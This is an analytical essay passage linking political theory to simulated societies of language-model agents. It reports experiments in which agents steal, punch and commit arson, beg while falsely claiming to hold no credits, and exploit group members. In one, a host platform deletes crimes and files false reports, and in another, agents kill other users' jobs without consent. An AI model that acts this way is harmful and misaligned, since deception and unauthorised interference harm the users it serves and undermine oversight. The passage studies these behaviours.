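Property is also a harder problem than naming. Agents choosing a name all gain from the same outcome, whereas each claimant to a block wants to keep it. Claimants must also act differently, with one taking the block and the other yielding. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which helps them agree on a name. But in Hawk-Dove, two agents that both fight lose 3 each, and if both yield, either would do better by fighting. The copies need a visible difference, such as who arrived first, and must respond to it in opposite ways.

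People can form conventions even when their interests conflict. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages in which landowners and labourers divided the harvest. Almost everyone within a village divided it on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

*Who Owns That?* (2026) evaluates language models' intuitions about ownership, but an agent could judge correctly who owns a block and still take it. A more direct test would have agents play Hawk-Dove for points, tell each one whether it arrived first, and gradually raise the prize until it exceeds the points lost to injury. Selfish agents would then stop yielding to whoever arrived first, while agents that had only picked up the human habit from their training data would continue.

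## Enforcement without a ruler, and how it can create one

A convention about possession holds because the holder of a block has its own reason to defend it. But some victims are too weak to fight back, and some harms are spread so thinly that no victim has much reason to. In those cases someone else has to punish the offender.

Suppose 50 agents share the pool and one of them floods the queue, so that each of the others loses 0.2 hours a night. Any agent could stop this for ten nights by spending 5 hours cancelling the offender's jobs. The other 49 would save 98 hours in total, but the agent that acted would save only 2 and spend 5, so each selfish agent waits for another to do it. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because agents that would benefit from punishing a free rider are tempted to leave the punishing to others. Threatening to punish agents that don't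 help doesn't remove the problem, since carrying out the threat also takes time.

Grim trigger avoided this problem because an agent that expects defection does best by defecting anyway. But with 50 agents, defecting to punish one of them also hurts the 48 others that did nothing wrong.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) models players who can give up part of what they own to protect everyone's property. In the Nash equilibrium, they contribute nothing. As in Hobbes, the solution is a ruler: a king who taxes the players to pay for protection can end the conflict completely.

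### Protection for sale

Some economists think that private firms could enforce the law in place of a ruler. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) surveys this literature, in which the best-known proposal is David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973). Friedman imagined several private police agencies working in the same area, each selling protection to its own customers. Customers could choose among different laws as well as different prices. When customers of two agencies had a dispute, the agencies would have good reason to bargain, because fighting is expensive.

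An agency at the pool could divide the 5 hours among 49 subscribers, at about 0.1 hours each. If a rival attacks one agent's jobs, the agency can refuse to help unless that agent has subscribed, so each agent has a reason to subscribe. That reason is weaker when the queue is flooded, because clearing it helps subscribers and non-subscribers equally.

Powell and Stringham also collect historical cases in which people kept order without courts. In seventeenth-century Amsterdam, traders boycotted anyone who defaulted on the options and short sales that the authorities refused to enforce. London stockbrokers wrote defaulters' names on a blackboard in Jonathan's Coffeehouse, and later turned the coffeehouse into a private club, which became the London Stock Exchange. Refusing to deal with a cheat takes little effort and may even save money. But this punishment requires something to exclude the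 cheat from, and no one can shut an agent out of a pool that nobody administers.

Most of these traders also lived under governments that punished robbery, so their cases are better evidence of how people enforce contracts than of how they prevent violence. One case from nineteenth-century West Africa is closer to anarchy. European caravans were strong enough to plunder the local producers of ivory, rubber and wax. The producers kept no stock and produced goods only after being paid, so the returning caravan found nothing to steal except what it had already bought. An agent that sells results could protect them in the same way by computing nothing until the customer has paid, but this would not protect its processors.

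### Nozick's dominant agency

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick accepted Friedman's starting point but argued that it would not last. Customers leave agencies that lose fights and join stronger ones, which makes those stronger still, until one agency dominates. It may then stop others from enforcing rules in ways that endanger its customers, provided it compensates the people it restricts by protecting them too. Nozick concluded that a minimal state could arise this way without anyone intending it or violating anyone's rights.

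Whether customers would concentrate like this depends on how decisive fighting is. If each agency fights in proportion to its size, and customers move every year until each agency's share of them matches its share of success in the previous year's fights, a lead grows when *m* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. The same was true of the agents at the pool. With *m* at 2, a 60–40 split of the customers becomes about 26 to 1 after three years. Nozick's prediction is therefore plausible where small advantages win fights outright, or where large agencies are much cheaper to run.

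In the mailing-list discussion *Anarcho-Capitalism Stability* (1997), the economist Robin Hanson asked what minimum state could stabilise Friedman's competing laws. Hanson assumed that national defence would need a large organisation, which could also enforce contracts between the smaller ones, and suggested that the biggest provider would have lower patrolling costs. A correspondent replied that small, specialised legal systems already do well, for example in labour relations and private communities. This is a reasonable point about settling disputes, but it is less convincing about winning fights.

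Two days later, Hanson raised the opposite worry, that agencies might cooperate too well. In some times and places, local monopolies of force seem to have left one another free to prey on their own people. Agencies that coordinate could also punish any agency that treated its people kindly or took in refugees. This is again collusion among sellers, but these sellers are armed and their customers may not be free to leave.

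### Protectors as predators

A guard who can keep robbers away can also rob the people he protects. In *War making and state making as organized crime*, the historian Charles Tilly compares European states to protection rackets "with the advantage of legitimacy". Boix (2014) argues in *State building in historical perspective* that a ruler has little reason to keep a contract with his subjects once he holds all the means of coercion.

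Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, modeled what happens when anyone can enter the protection business. Each person chooses to farm or to rob. A farmer has one unit of effort to divide between growing food and guarding it. In their simplest example, the share of the crop that a farmer keeps from bandits equals the effort spent on guarding. A farmer does best by spending half on each, which produces half a unit of food and protects half of that, leaving 0.25 units. People switch occupations until bandits earn the same as farmers, which happens when half the population robs.

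Shared guards are more efficient than private ones. If each member of a group gives *z* to common defence, everyone gets protection worth √*z*, so a quarter of a unit from each member protects as well as half a unit of private guarding. If all members gave 0.25, the best amount for the group, each would earn 0.39. But in a group of ten, each member receives only a tenth of the benefit of its own contribution. By the model's formulas, each gives only 0.0025 and earns 0.27, barely more than it would without a group.

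A profit-seeking ruler can fix this by hiring guards and collecting tribute. Konrad and Skaperdas give an example in which the ruler takes from farmers more easily than bandits do. Banditry disappears, but farmers now spend two thirds of their effort protecting their crops from the ruler, and everyone else earns 0.15 instead of 0.25. Total output is higher than under anarchy only if the ruler's elite corps is less than a sixth of the population.

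Ruling is profitable, so rival lords enter. They compete by hiring warriors to seize and hold farmers rather than by offering lower tribute. For simplicity, Konrad and Skaperdas assume that lords extract no more easily than bandits, so farmers still earn 0.25. Lords keep entering until ruling pays about as well as farming. By then, the warriors have used up everything that the guards saved. Everyone earns roughly 0.25, and since output is the sum of all incomes, output per head is also back to about 0.25.

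A self-governing group living among such lords has to match their warriors. With two lords, each member must spend half its effort on war and gets less than a third of what a farmer gets under a lord, so nobody would choose to form such a group. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which one survived, although they do not rule out the possibility.

### Can the subjects leave?

The farmers in this model are tied to their land. Konrad and Skaperdas acknowledge that rulers who compete for mobile subjects may lower taxes instead, and that this kind of competition is common today. Software is much easier to move than a farm. A company whose agent pays too much tribute at one pool can move it to another, if there is another that will admit it. The owner of the processors cannot escape tribute this way, and Hanson's cartel would prevent the agents from doing so too.

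Powell and Stringham report another reply, from history. Bruce Benson argues that groups of a hundred in Anglo-Saxon England policed themselves and made wrongdoers compensate their victims. Kings then discovered that they could raise revenue from justice. They added fines payable to themselves and, by the time of the Norman invasion, took the compensation too, which left victims little reason to pursue offenders. This history is evidence that order can come before a state and that rulers do not take over in order to improve it. It gives no reassurance that such order is stable, because kings took over the private system Benson admired.

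### Nine agents and one ruler

An early experiment with language models appeared to re-enact Hobbes's story. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put nine agents running GPT-3.5 in a world with too little food. Each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent could farm, trade, donate or rob. The victim of a robbery could concede or resist, and the chance of winning a fight depended on the two agents' strength. An agent that conceded became the robber's subordinate and could expect protection from other robbers.

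In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, this took 21 days, and robberies at first made up more than 60% of actions. Across 85 runs, including those with altered settings, robbery fell from an average of 39% of actions before a ruler emerged to 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade from 13% to 23%, but no agent ever donated anything.

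The rules made this ending very likely. Submission was permanent, and if a superior conceded to someone else, all its subordinates went with it. Groups could therefore merge but never split, and eight concessions between separate groups were enough to put all nine agents under one ruler. The only way to avoid a ruler was for agents to stop conceding, which sometimes happened when Dai and colleagues made the model's choices more predictable. When they halved the setting that controls this, agents only robbed and resisted.

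The experiment's rules also secured part of the peace, because the instructions barred subordinates from acting against their superior and the software made them accept whatever the superior took. The agents could remember only their last 30 events. When Dai and colleagues cut this to a single day, a ruler took more than 90 days to emerge on average, apparently because agents forgot their defeats and went on fighting. The experiment shows that an old model would submit after losing often enough, but not where agents would end up if they could change their minds about submitting.

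### Centres of authority that agents can leave

In October 2026, *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) gave agents that choice. Thirty agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna formed groups around "centres", agents to which the others handed their decisions. An agent on its own bore a cost of 1 per round, while a group of any size split a single cost of 1 equally. Members other than the centre lost a further 0.6 for giving up control. Joining therefore left an agent better off only in groups of at least three, where its share of the cost was at most a third and its total loss was less than 1.

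The centre could exploit any member by taking 0.4 from it in each of five rounds before the member had a chance to leave. Allowing for a 1% chance that play stopped after each round, this earned the centre about 1.96 per victim. Once the victim left, the centre had fewer members to share the cost with. In a group of seven, permanently losing one member would reduce the centre's long-run payoff by about 2.26, more than it gained from exploitation. In a group of eight, the loss would be only 1.70, so exploitation would be profitable. Each member matters less to the centre as the group grows. For every group to be worth joining and every centre to have reason not to exploit its members, 30 agents need at least five centres.

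Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations of 20 periods each, with one opportunity to reorganise per period. Half began with one centre over all 30 agents and half with no centre. Several centres of workable size, with three to seven agents each, coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, and every simulation had such periods. No simulation settled into a stable arrangement. Groups grew, in some cases to 14 agents, their centres exploited members, the victims left, and new groups formed.

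The contrast with Artificial Leviathan fits the reply to Konrad and Skaperdas, since no permanent ruler emerged when subjects could leave. But the models and the games also differed, so the freedom to leave may not fully explain the contrast. Members also gained little from that freedom. Centres took 92% of the benefits of cooperation in the simulations that began without a centre, and 104% in those that began with one, where members would have been better off alone.

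Leaving was a weak punishment because centres could replace the agents they lost. The calculation above assumes that a lost member is never replaced, but in the simulations new members arrived and old ones often got the chance to return. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave the same decisions to a more capable model, GPT-6 Sol, which began new exploitation in 42% of cases, compared with 32% for Luna. Where only Sol exploited, its explanations mostly cited expected replacements, while Luna's emphasised the higher costs of a smaller group. The software also released every exploited member at the next opportunity, so a centre could not stop anyone from leaving, as a real predator would try to do.

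### Refusing an action instead of punishing it

If punishment takes resources and punishers are dangerous, agents might do better with a system that makes offences impossible. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested this idea in a simulated town of ten agents, all running a Grok model from xAI. They rebuilt the town from the published materials of Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a Grok society had collapsed into violence. Agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson.

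The system is a shared record. Each agent signs every action and submits it as an entry. A short set of rules, called a type, defines which entries are valid, and software checks each entry before the action takes effect. If the type forbids stealing, an attempted theft does not take effect. The checks cover only what a computer can always decide, such as which tool an agent used and how often, so they cannot detect a lie in a permitted message.

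Hyland-Wood and colleagues carried out 79 runs in four studies. In the first two studies, the agents committed no crimes in any of the eight runs where the type forbade all four offences, and the software refused 124 attempts. One of those towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. Signing every action without refusing or punishing any made no meaningful difference to crime.

Punishment did much worse than prevention. In the second study, victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime. They reported 16% of crimes when the proof had to come from witnesses and 4% when it came from the signed record. Both versions had more crime than the town with no enforcement, with 267 and 260 crimes over five runs compared with 191. This is a small example of the second-order problem, since even a short walk stopped most agents from reporting.

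In the third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third of them. The record proved 92% of the reports, while witnesses proved 42%. The town with the record had fewer crimes, 118 compared with 154. Another drawback of reporting was that offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

One agent, called Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of its 57 sanctions. When a sanctioned agent committed another crime, it did so within about an hour of game time in half of the cases. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a loss. Anchor resembles Hobbes's glory-seekers more than a selfish agent, and a fine does little to deter an agent that enjoys conflict.

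A purely selfish agent might have carried on too. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly calculate that an offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points even when proof was certain, which was less than the gain. Victims would have had to report at least 38% of crimes to change that. The experiment therefore tested a weak penalty on an unusually stubborn offender, and it doesn't show that punishment fails against AI agents in general. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain (11 compared with 28), although their instructions also told them that it was certain.

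### The host that cheated

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action. An ordinary central server could have done the same, so the shared record was unnecessary. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them, which also owned Anchor, run the platform. In half the runs, this organisation cheated by letting its own agents' crimes through, deleting them from the log, and filing false reports against the other organisations' agents.

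The alternative was a record that each organisation checked for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's own accepted it. Each row of the table covers five runs.

| Platform | The organisation that owned Anchor | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host | Honest | 0 | None filed |
| Central host | Cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record | Honest | 0 | None filed |
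| Shared record | Cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. It resembles the protector in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, which can prey on the others because it holds the only means of enforcement. The result is not surprising, since Hyland-Wood and colleagues wrote the cheats as fixed scripts and the rules of the shared record blocked them by design. The victims' behaviour is more informative. The honest organisations' agents filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded, and no agent proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. A selfish agent would have stopped complaining or looked for another remedy.

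The shared record also has a weakness the study did not test. If every other organisation must accept an action, any one of them can block it. The cheating organisation never vetoed honest work, but a rival at the pool could refuse every job its competitor submitted. If two of three organisations conspired, they could also uphold a false report against the third.

All the agents ran one model, each condition had only three to five runs, and the profile of a single agent produced most of the crime. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind the record, and all three designed its rule system. They registered their plans in advance and published the data, which makes favourable reporting harder, but they could still have chosen a test that favoured their design. The agents could not attack the protocol, and the researchers controlled the program that reliably carried out whatever the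 record allowed. At the pool, whoever physically controls the processors could ignore the record.

Some independent evidence supports preferring prevention. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulated market of 18 agents, by Ng and Shen (2026), in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court.

### Who writes the rule?

A shared record removes the freedom to seize resources that defines Hirshleifer's anarchy, but it does not create a ruler. An agent using the record cannot steal a block of processor time, however strong it is, and no agent or company gives orders. This arrangement is neither anarchy nor hierarchy as Hirshleifer described them. It also avoids Hobbes's complaint about promises, because nobody has to trust an agent's promise not to do something that the software blocks.

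Anarchy remains among the companies, one level above the machines. Each company decides whether to join the record, whether to keep running the software, and whether to attack from a machine outside it. No one can force a company to stay, so the arrangement is still a modus vivendi, though a more secure one, and lasts only while each company gains more from membership than from leaving. If a company expects to win an open fight for the pool, the shared software gives it no reason to stay.

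Somebody must also decide what counts as theft. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call the rules "a social choice" that the parties have to agree on, but in the experiments the researchers chose which four tools to forbid. When they allowed a limited number of crimes, they based the limits on Australian crime statistics. Such choices can be worth a great deal, as in Chupilkin's simulated markets, where most of the gains went to whichever side did not post the prices. A rule that every block belongs to whoever holds it today would be easy to enforce and would favour whichever company arrived first.

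The parties also cannot settle the rules permanently, because a workable set of rules needs amendments as agents find ways around it. In one run with limits on each type of crime, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching. If any change requires everyone's consent, the company that benefits from the old rule can block it. If a majority is enough, two companies can vote to divide the third's share of the pool between them, and the software will enforce their decision.

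## Simulated societies of AI agents under scarcity and conflict

In simulations, groups of language-model agents have been able to take from one another through theft, votes or cancelled jobs. Some groups did so constantly and others hardly ever, and several groups failed without anyone taking anything.

### Robots that shared a charger

In the mid-1990s, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the ethologist David McFarland built robots in Brussels that had to share a supply of energy. As Steels recalled in the magazine Cabinet, the robots recharged at a station in an arena, but lamps inside several boxes drained the same supply. Pushing a box turned off its lamp for a while, which left more energy for the station. No robot could push enough boxes alone to keep itself from running out of energy.

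When two robots shared the arena, one pushed boxes while the other charged, until the working robot ran low on energy and pushed the other out of the charging station. A robot that found too little energy at the station worked longer on its next turn, and one that found plenty worked less. The two settled into nearly equal turns. Later, one robot began to work half as long as the other, and the robot working longer nearly collapsed.

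Steels traced the change to luck. Suppose each robot needs 10 units of energy to recharge, and each minute of pushing leaves one unit for the other robot. If the first robot misses a box and pushes for only 9 minutes, the second is one unit short and pushes for 11. The first now has a unit to spare and cuts its work to 8 minutes, which leaves the second two units short. Both robots had the same hardware and software, and neither had the goal of exploiting the other. An unequal arrangement can therefore develop between identical agents under fair rules, without threats to maintain it.

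### A town with laws and no police

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town in five parallel worlds, each with ten language-model agents, for 15 days. Four worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Akkil and colleagues chose these models partly to save money, and most were not their developers' best.

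Each agent lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. An agent could also give credits away or steal up to ten from a nearby agent. Other tools let agents talk, publish, make proposals, punch one another and burn down buildings.

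Written rules banned theft, violence and arson, and the tool descriptions repeated that these acts were illegal, but agents could still use the tools to commit them. Agents could report a crime at a police station. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who rebuilt the town with working enforcement, noted that the original designers had made sure these reports had no effect.

So far this matches Hirshleifer's definition of anarchy, because agents could seize credits and no higher authority would intervene. The town started without a ruler, but its software carried out any proposal that had 70% support, so any seven of the ten agents could rule it by voting together. They could amend the constitution, move credits between agents, or delete a member. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that built the town, describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

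| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (dead within 7 days) | 2 | 2 | No votes |

The crime counts come from Emergence AI, and most of the voting figures come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. Gizmodo treats the last column as the share of proposals that passed, but Akkil and colleagues give Claude's 98% as the share of individual votes in favour, and the other percentages probably measure the same thing. The crime counts are rough, since the paper's breakdown by agent for the mixed world adds up to 237 rather than 352.

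The level of violence did not predict whether a society survived. The Grok and Gemini worlds both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but every agent in the Grok world died, while Gemini's world was an anarchy that lasted and lost no agents. The GPT-5-mini agents barely fought, but they fell below the viability minimum and died because they didn't do what they needed to do to stay alive.

On the first day in the Grok world, an agent called Blackbox punched Anchor, the main offender in the rebuilt town, and Anchor punched back at once. Just over an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. By the end of the day, five agents had committed offences. Retaliation was quick, as recommended in the theory of repeated games, but it set off further attacks instead of deterring them.

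The Claude agents passed twelve measures within the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, and had added 32 articles to the constitution by the end. They almost never voted against anything. But they were not especially honest. Akkil and colleagues compared the agents' messages with the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world where an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while it still held some. The next highest count was seven, in the mixed world. A lie told to five neighbours counted as five cases, so the 18 may come from only a handful of schemes. An agent that cares about its own survival can take from others by begging as well as by theft, and a count of punches and fires does not include this.

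Agents also tried to trade favours and mostly failed. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two such trades across all five worlds, and in one of these the seller returned the money. No bribe to harm a third party went through, because each time the payment never arrived, the other side did not do its part, or the money was returned. Hobbes would have expected this where nothing enforces a promise, although some agents may simply have changed their minds.

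### When models live together

Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model broke the rules in its own world and in the mixed one. The table gives violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Emergence AI's post also suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

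The evidence about Claude is limited to three acts by one agent, Kade, in more than 4,000 actions. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this world, had burned down Kade's home twice and the town library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, but committed no offence against anyone else. This looks more like tit for tat than misconduct learned from its neighbours.

Grok's tenfold drop is much larger, but the agents' roles are another possible explanation. Grok played only three of the ten roles in the mixed world. Gemini played the other two agents from that first-day fight, Flora and the conflict-seeking Anchor. It would be fairer to compare Grok's three agents in the mixed world with the agents that had the same roles in the Grok world. Roles are unlikely to explain everything, because in Kade's role, violations made up 3.6% of actions when Grok played it and 0.07% when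 Claude did.

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown of the mixed world. Crime there rose quickly and then levelled off. Seven members of the population had died by then, which seems enough to explain the levelling off, though Akkil and colleagues raise the possibility that the population had learned restraint.

All these figures come from one run per world. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say that the broad outcome stayed the same while the numbers varied. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large differences between runs under identical rules, which is a reason not to rely on any single number. The town's setup also nudged residents towards conflict. Each agent had a need for "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, while also calling violence criminal. One role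 included the instruction to "take what you can". Models may have differed in how much weight they gave each of these instructions, so the crime counts partly measure how each model interpreted contradictory instructions.

### A lake that can run dry

Every agent in Emergence World started with the same needs and three credits, so the comparison cannot show how much scarcity mattered. Scarcity is easier to vary in a simulated fishery. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake.

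Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave at the end of a month doubles, up to a limit of 100. Five agents that take 10 tons each leave 50, which grows back to 100, so they can repeat this catch indefinitely. If they take 12 each, they leave 40, which becomes 80. The next month they leave 20, which becomes 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. Each has then caught 32 tons in total, compared with the 120 it would have caught in a year at 10 tons a month.

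*Cooperate or Collapse* points out that even a purely selfish agent must weigh today's catch against future ones. An extra ton caught now means two fewer tons next month, so a patient agent that owns the lake holds back. But if five agents share the lake and split next month's loss equally, the one that takes the extra ton loses only 0.4 tons later. It comes out 0.6 tons ahead, while the group as a whole ends up a ton behind. A selfish agent therefore overfishes unless the others would respond or a rule stops it.

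Agents might also overfish because they can't work out what will happen. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) considers this explanation and uses a prompt that gives each agent a threshold (10 tons in the example), with a warning that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more. This hint could help an agent that is bad at arithmetic, but it gives a selfish agent no new reason to hold back, because that agent already knew that the others would lose more from its extra ton than it would gain.

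### Laws for a shrinking lake

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make their own laws and changed how many of them the lake could feed. Five agents fished for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish a round. An agent that caught less drew on its savings and dropped out permanently if they ran out.

In the version without laws, the agents could talk but had no way to make agreements binding. In the version with laws, which Rehm called GovSim-SelfGovern, an agent could write a rule as a short computer program. Software tested the program and showed voters a preview of its effects. If a majority voted for it, it applied in all later rounds. A law could cap catches, fine agents, share out savings or expel a member. These groups were less anarchic than the town, because the software enforced every law that passed.

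Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, so every percentage in the table is based on 40 runs. A run counted as a success if the group reached the last round and nobody had starved, even if the group had expelled a member.

| Lake | Sustainable catch at the end | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 units | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
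| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant lake, the success rate was 22.5 percentage points higher with laws, a difference of nine runs out of 40. If laws made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to about 21%. The effect was also positive in only five of the eight models. A real benefit is plausible, but these runs do not establish it. Groups without laws also managed the abundant lake successfully in more than half of their runs.

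The advantage disappeared in the smallest lake. A catch of 28 units feeds exactly four agents, so the group had to expel somebody, find food elsewhere or let somebody starve. Across the three lakes, laws whose preview named the agents to be expelled made up 17% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed.

Self-interest explains part of this. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own proposal 85% of the time when the preview showed that another agent would be expelled, and 3% of the time when it showed that the proposer itself would be. But in the smallest lake, agents that an expulsion law would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time. A selfish agent should have voted for a law that removed a competitor and left it more fish. The proposals may also have been too drastic, since most would have expelled at least two members at once.

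The agents' reluctance to expel was also fairly shallow. Rehm took one expulsion law from a run and put different versions of it to the vote. Agents approved it 8% of the time when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen in a later round. At least two thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most of them had understood what the law would do.

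A single added sentence changed the votes even more. In the smallest lake, agents voted 34% of the time for a law that expelled them. A sentence about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Asking whether these agents are selfish by nature makes little sense if one sentence can change the answer this much.

Two changes each raised the success rate in the smallest lake to 27.5%. When the agents reasoned at length before acting, they proposed and passed more expulsions, and all 11 of their successes involved a smaller group. When they started with a shared treasury of 100 units, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The treasury mostly removed the scarcity rather than helping the agents cope with it, because it could cover a shortfall of 7 units per round for 14 rounds and the game lasted 12.

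Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone raised the success rate to 15%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Hobbes's remedy ended the deadlock over expulsion, since every expulsion law now passed. But the dictators enacted slightly fewer laws than majorities did, and sole power did not help them identify which laws would save the group.

### One agent for each user

The residents of the town and the lake had their own survival to protect, but the agents at the pool work for someone else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in that position. Each user had a different request, and the requests competed for something shared. The study compared a team in which each agent served one user with a single agent that served everyone. Agents in a team could message one another unless the researchers removed the channel.

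One of the four settings closely resembles the pool. Between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Any agent could submit jobs and could also kill or shrink somebody else's.

The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5. Scores in the first two rows are percentages of the best possible value.

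| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token budget | Value of finished jobs | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups of friends or travellers shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the team did. When agents could not message each other, teams with a token budget achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. The clinic was an exception because its agents could also read shared notes about patients. Teams of Opus 5 agents there did better without messaging.

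With the token budget, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times in an average run. Sonnet 5 did so less than once per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually finished more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, even though the interference resembles the nightly raiding that Hirshleifer's model would predict. Some jobs had to be dropped, and an agent that killed the less urgent ones was choosing which, though the users who owned them had no say.

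The larger problem was that many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. An agent that never submits its user's jobs is not acting selfishly, because it leaves tokens for others, but it also fails the one person it works for.

The remedies that worked also suggest that the agents were willing to cooperate but needed guidance on how to do it. Paliskara and colleagues gave the token teams a leader with no jobs of its own. Teams with a leader did better at every size, even when the leader could only give advice. Selfish agents would have ignored advice to give up tokens. In the code queue, telling Opus 5 agents which changes mattered most was enough for the team to outperform the single agent. At the clinic, three extra instructions, including one not to end a call before booking the patient, raised the teams' scores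 to 95.3% and 91.8%.

Some failures happened because messages arrived too late, which was not the agents' fault. In the group orders, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73% of the runs they had previously failed, compared with 46% when the same cases were rerun without the block.

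These experiments therefore only partly support Hobbes. A group with a single decision-maker did better, but much of the advantage came from having all the information in one place. An adviser with no power, or a shared list of priorities, could provide a good part of that advantage.

### Selfishness and confusion

One way to tell selfishness from confusion is to check whether an agent could have done better for itself by changing only its own behaviour. If it could have, rational self-interest cannot explain the failure.

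*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which fifty GPT agents each received a routing tip and chose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty, which raised the average journey from 64 to 95 minutes. Rational egoists would not have stayed on the crowded road, because any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In a mixed group of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

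The agents on the road reasoned alike, so they crowded together while trying to avoid the crowd. As in Hawk-Dove, a visible difference between agents can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that shared limited capacity and could complete at most eight jobs. Groups running Sol, an OpenAI model, completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Agents with different numbers requested the most popular option about as often overall as agents with a common number, but their requests were spread more evenly across the groups. Different numbers did not help Haiku, an Anthropic model whose agents chose the same option every time.

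By the same test, the idle token agents and the starving GPT-5-mini agents were incompetent rather than selfish. The agents at Rehm's middle lake probably were too. The lake supplied just enough fish for five agents over the whole game, provided that they saved some of the early surplus for the lean rounds. Saving was in a selfish agent's interest, yet 95% of the groups failed with or without laws. Incompetence may not fully explain these failures, because overfishing by others may have left some agents with nothing to save. Thefts in the town and votes against one's own expulsion, however, are what a selfish agent would choose if it expected no consequences.

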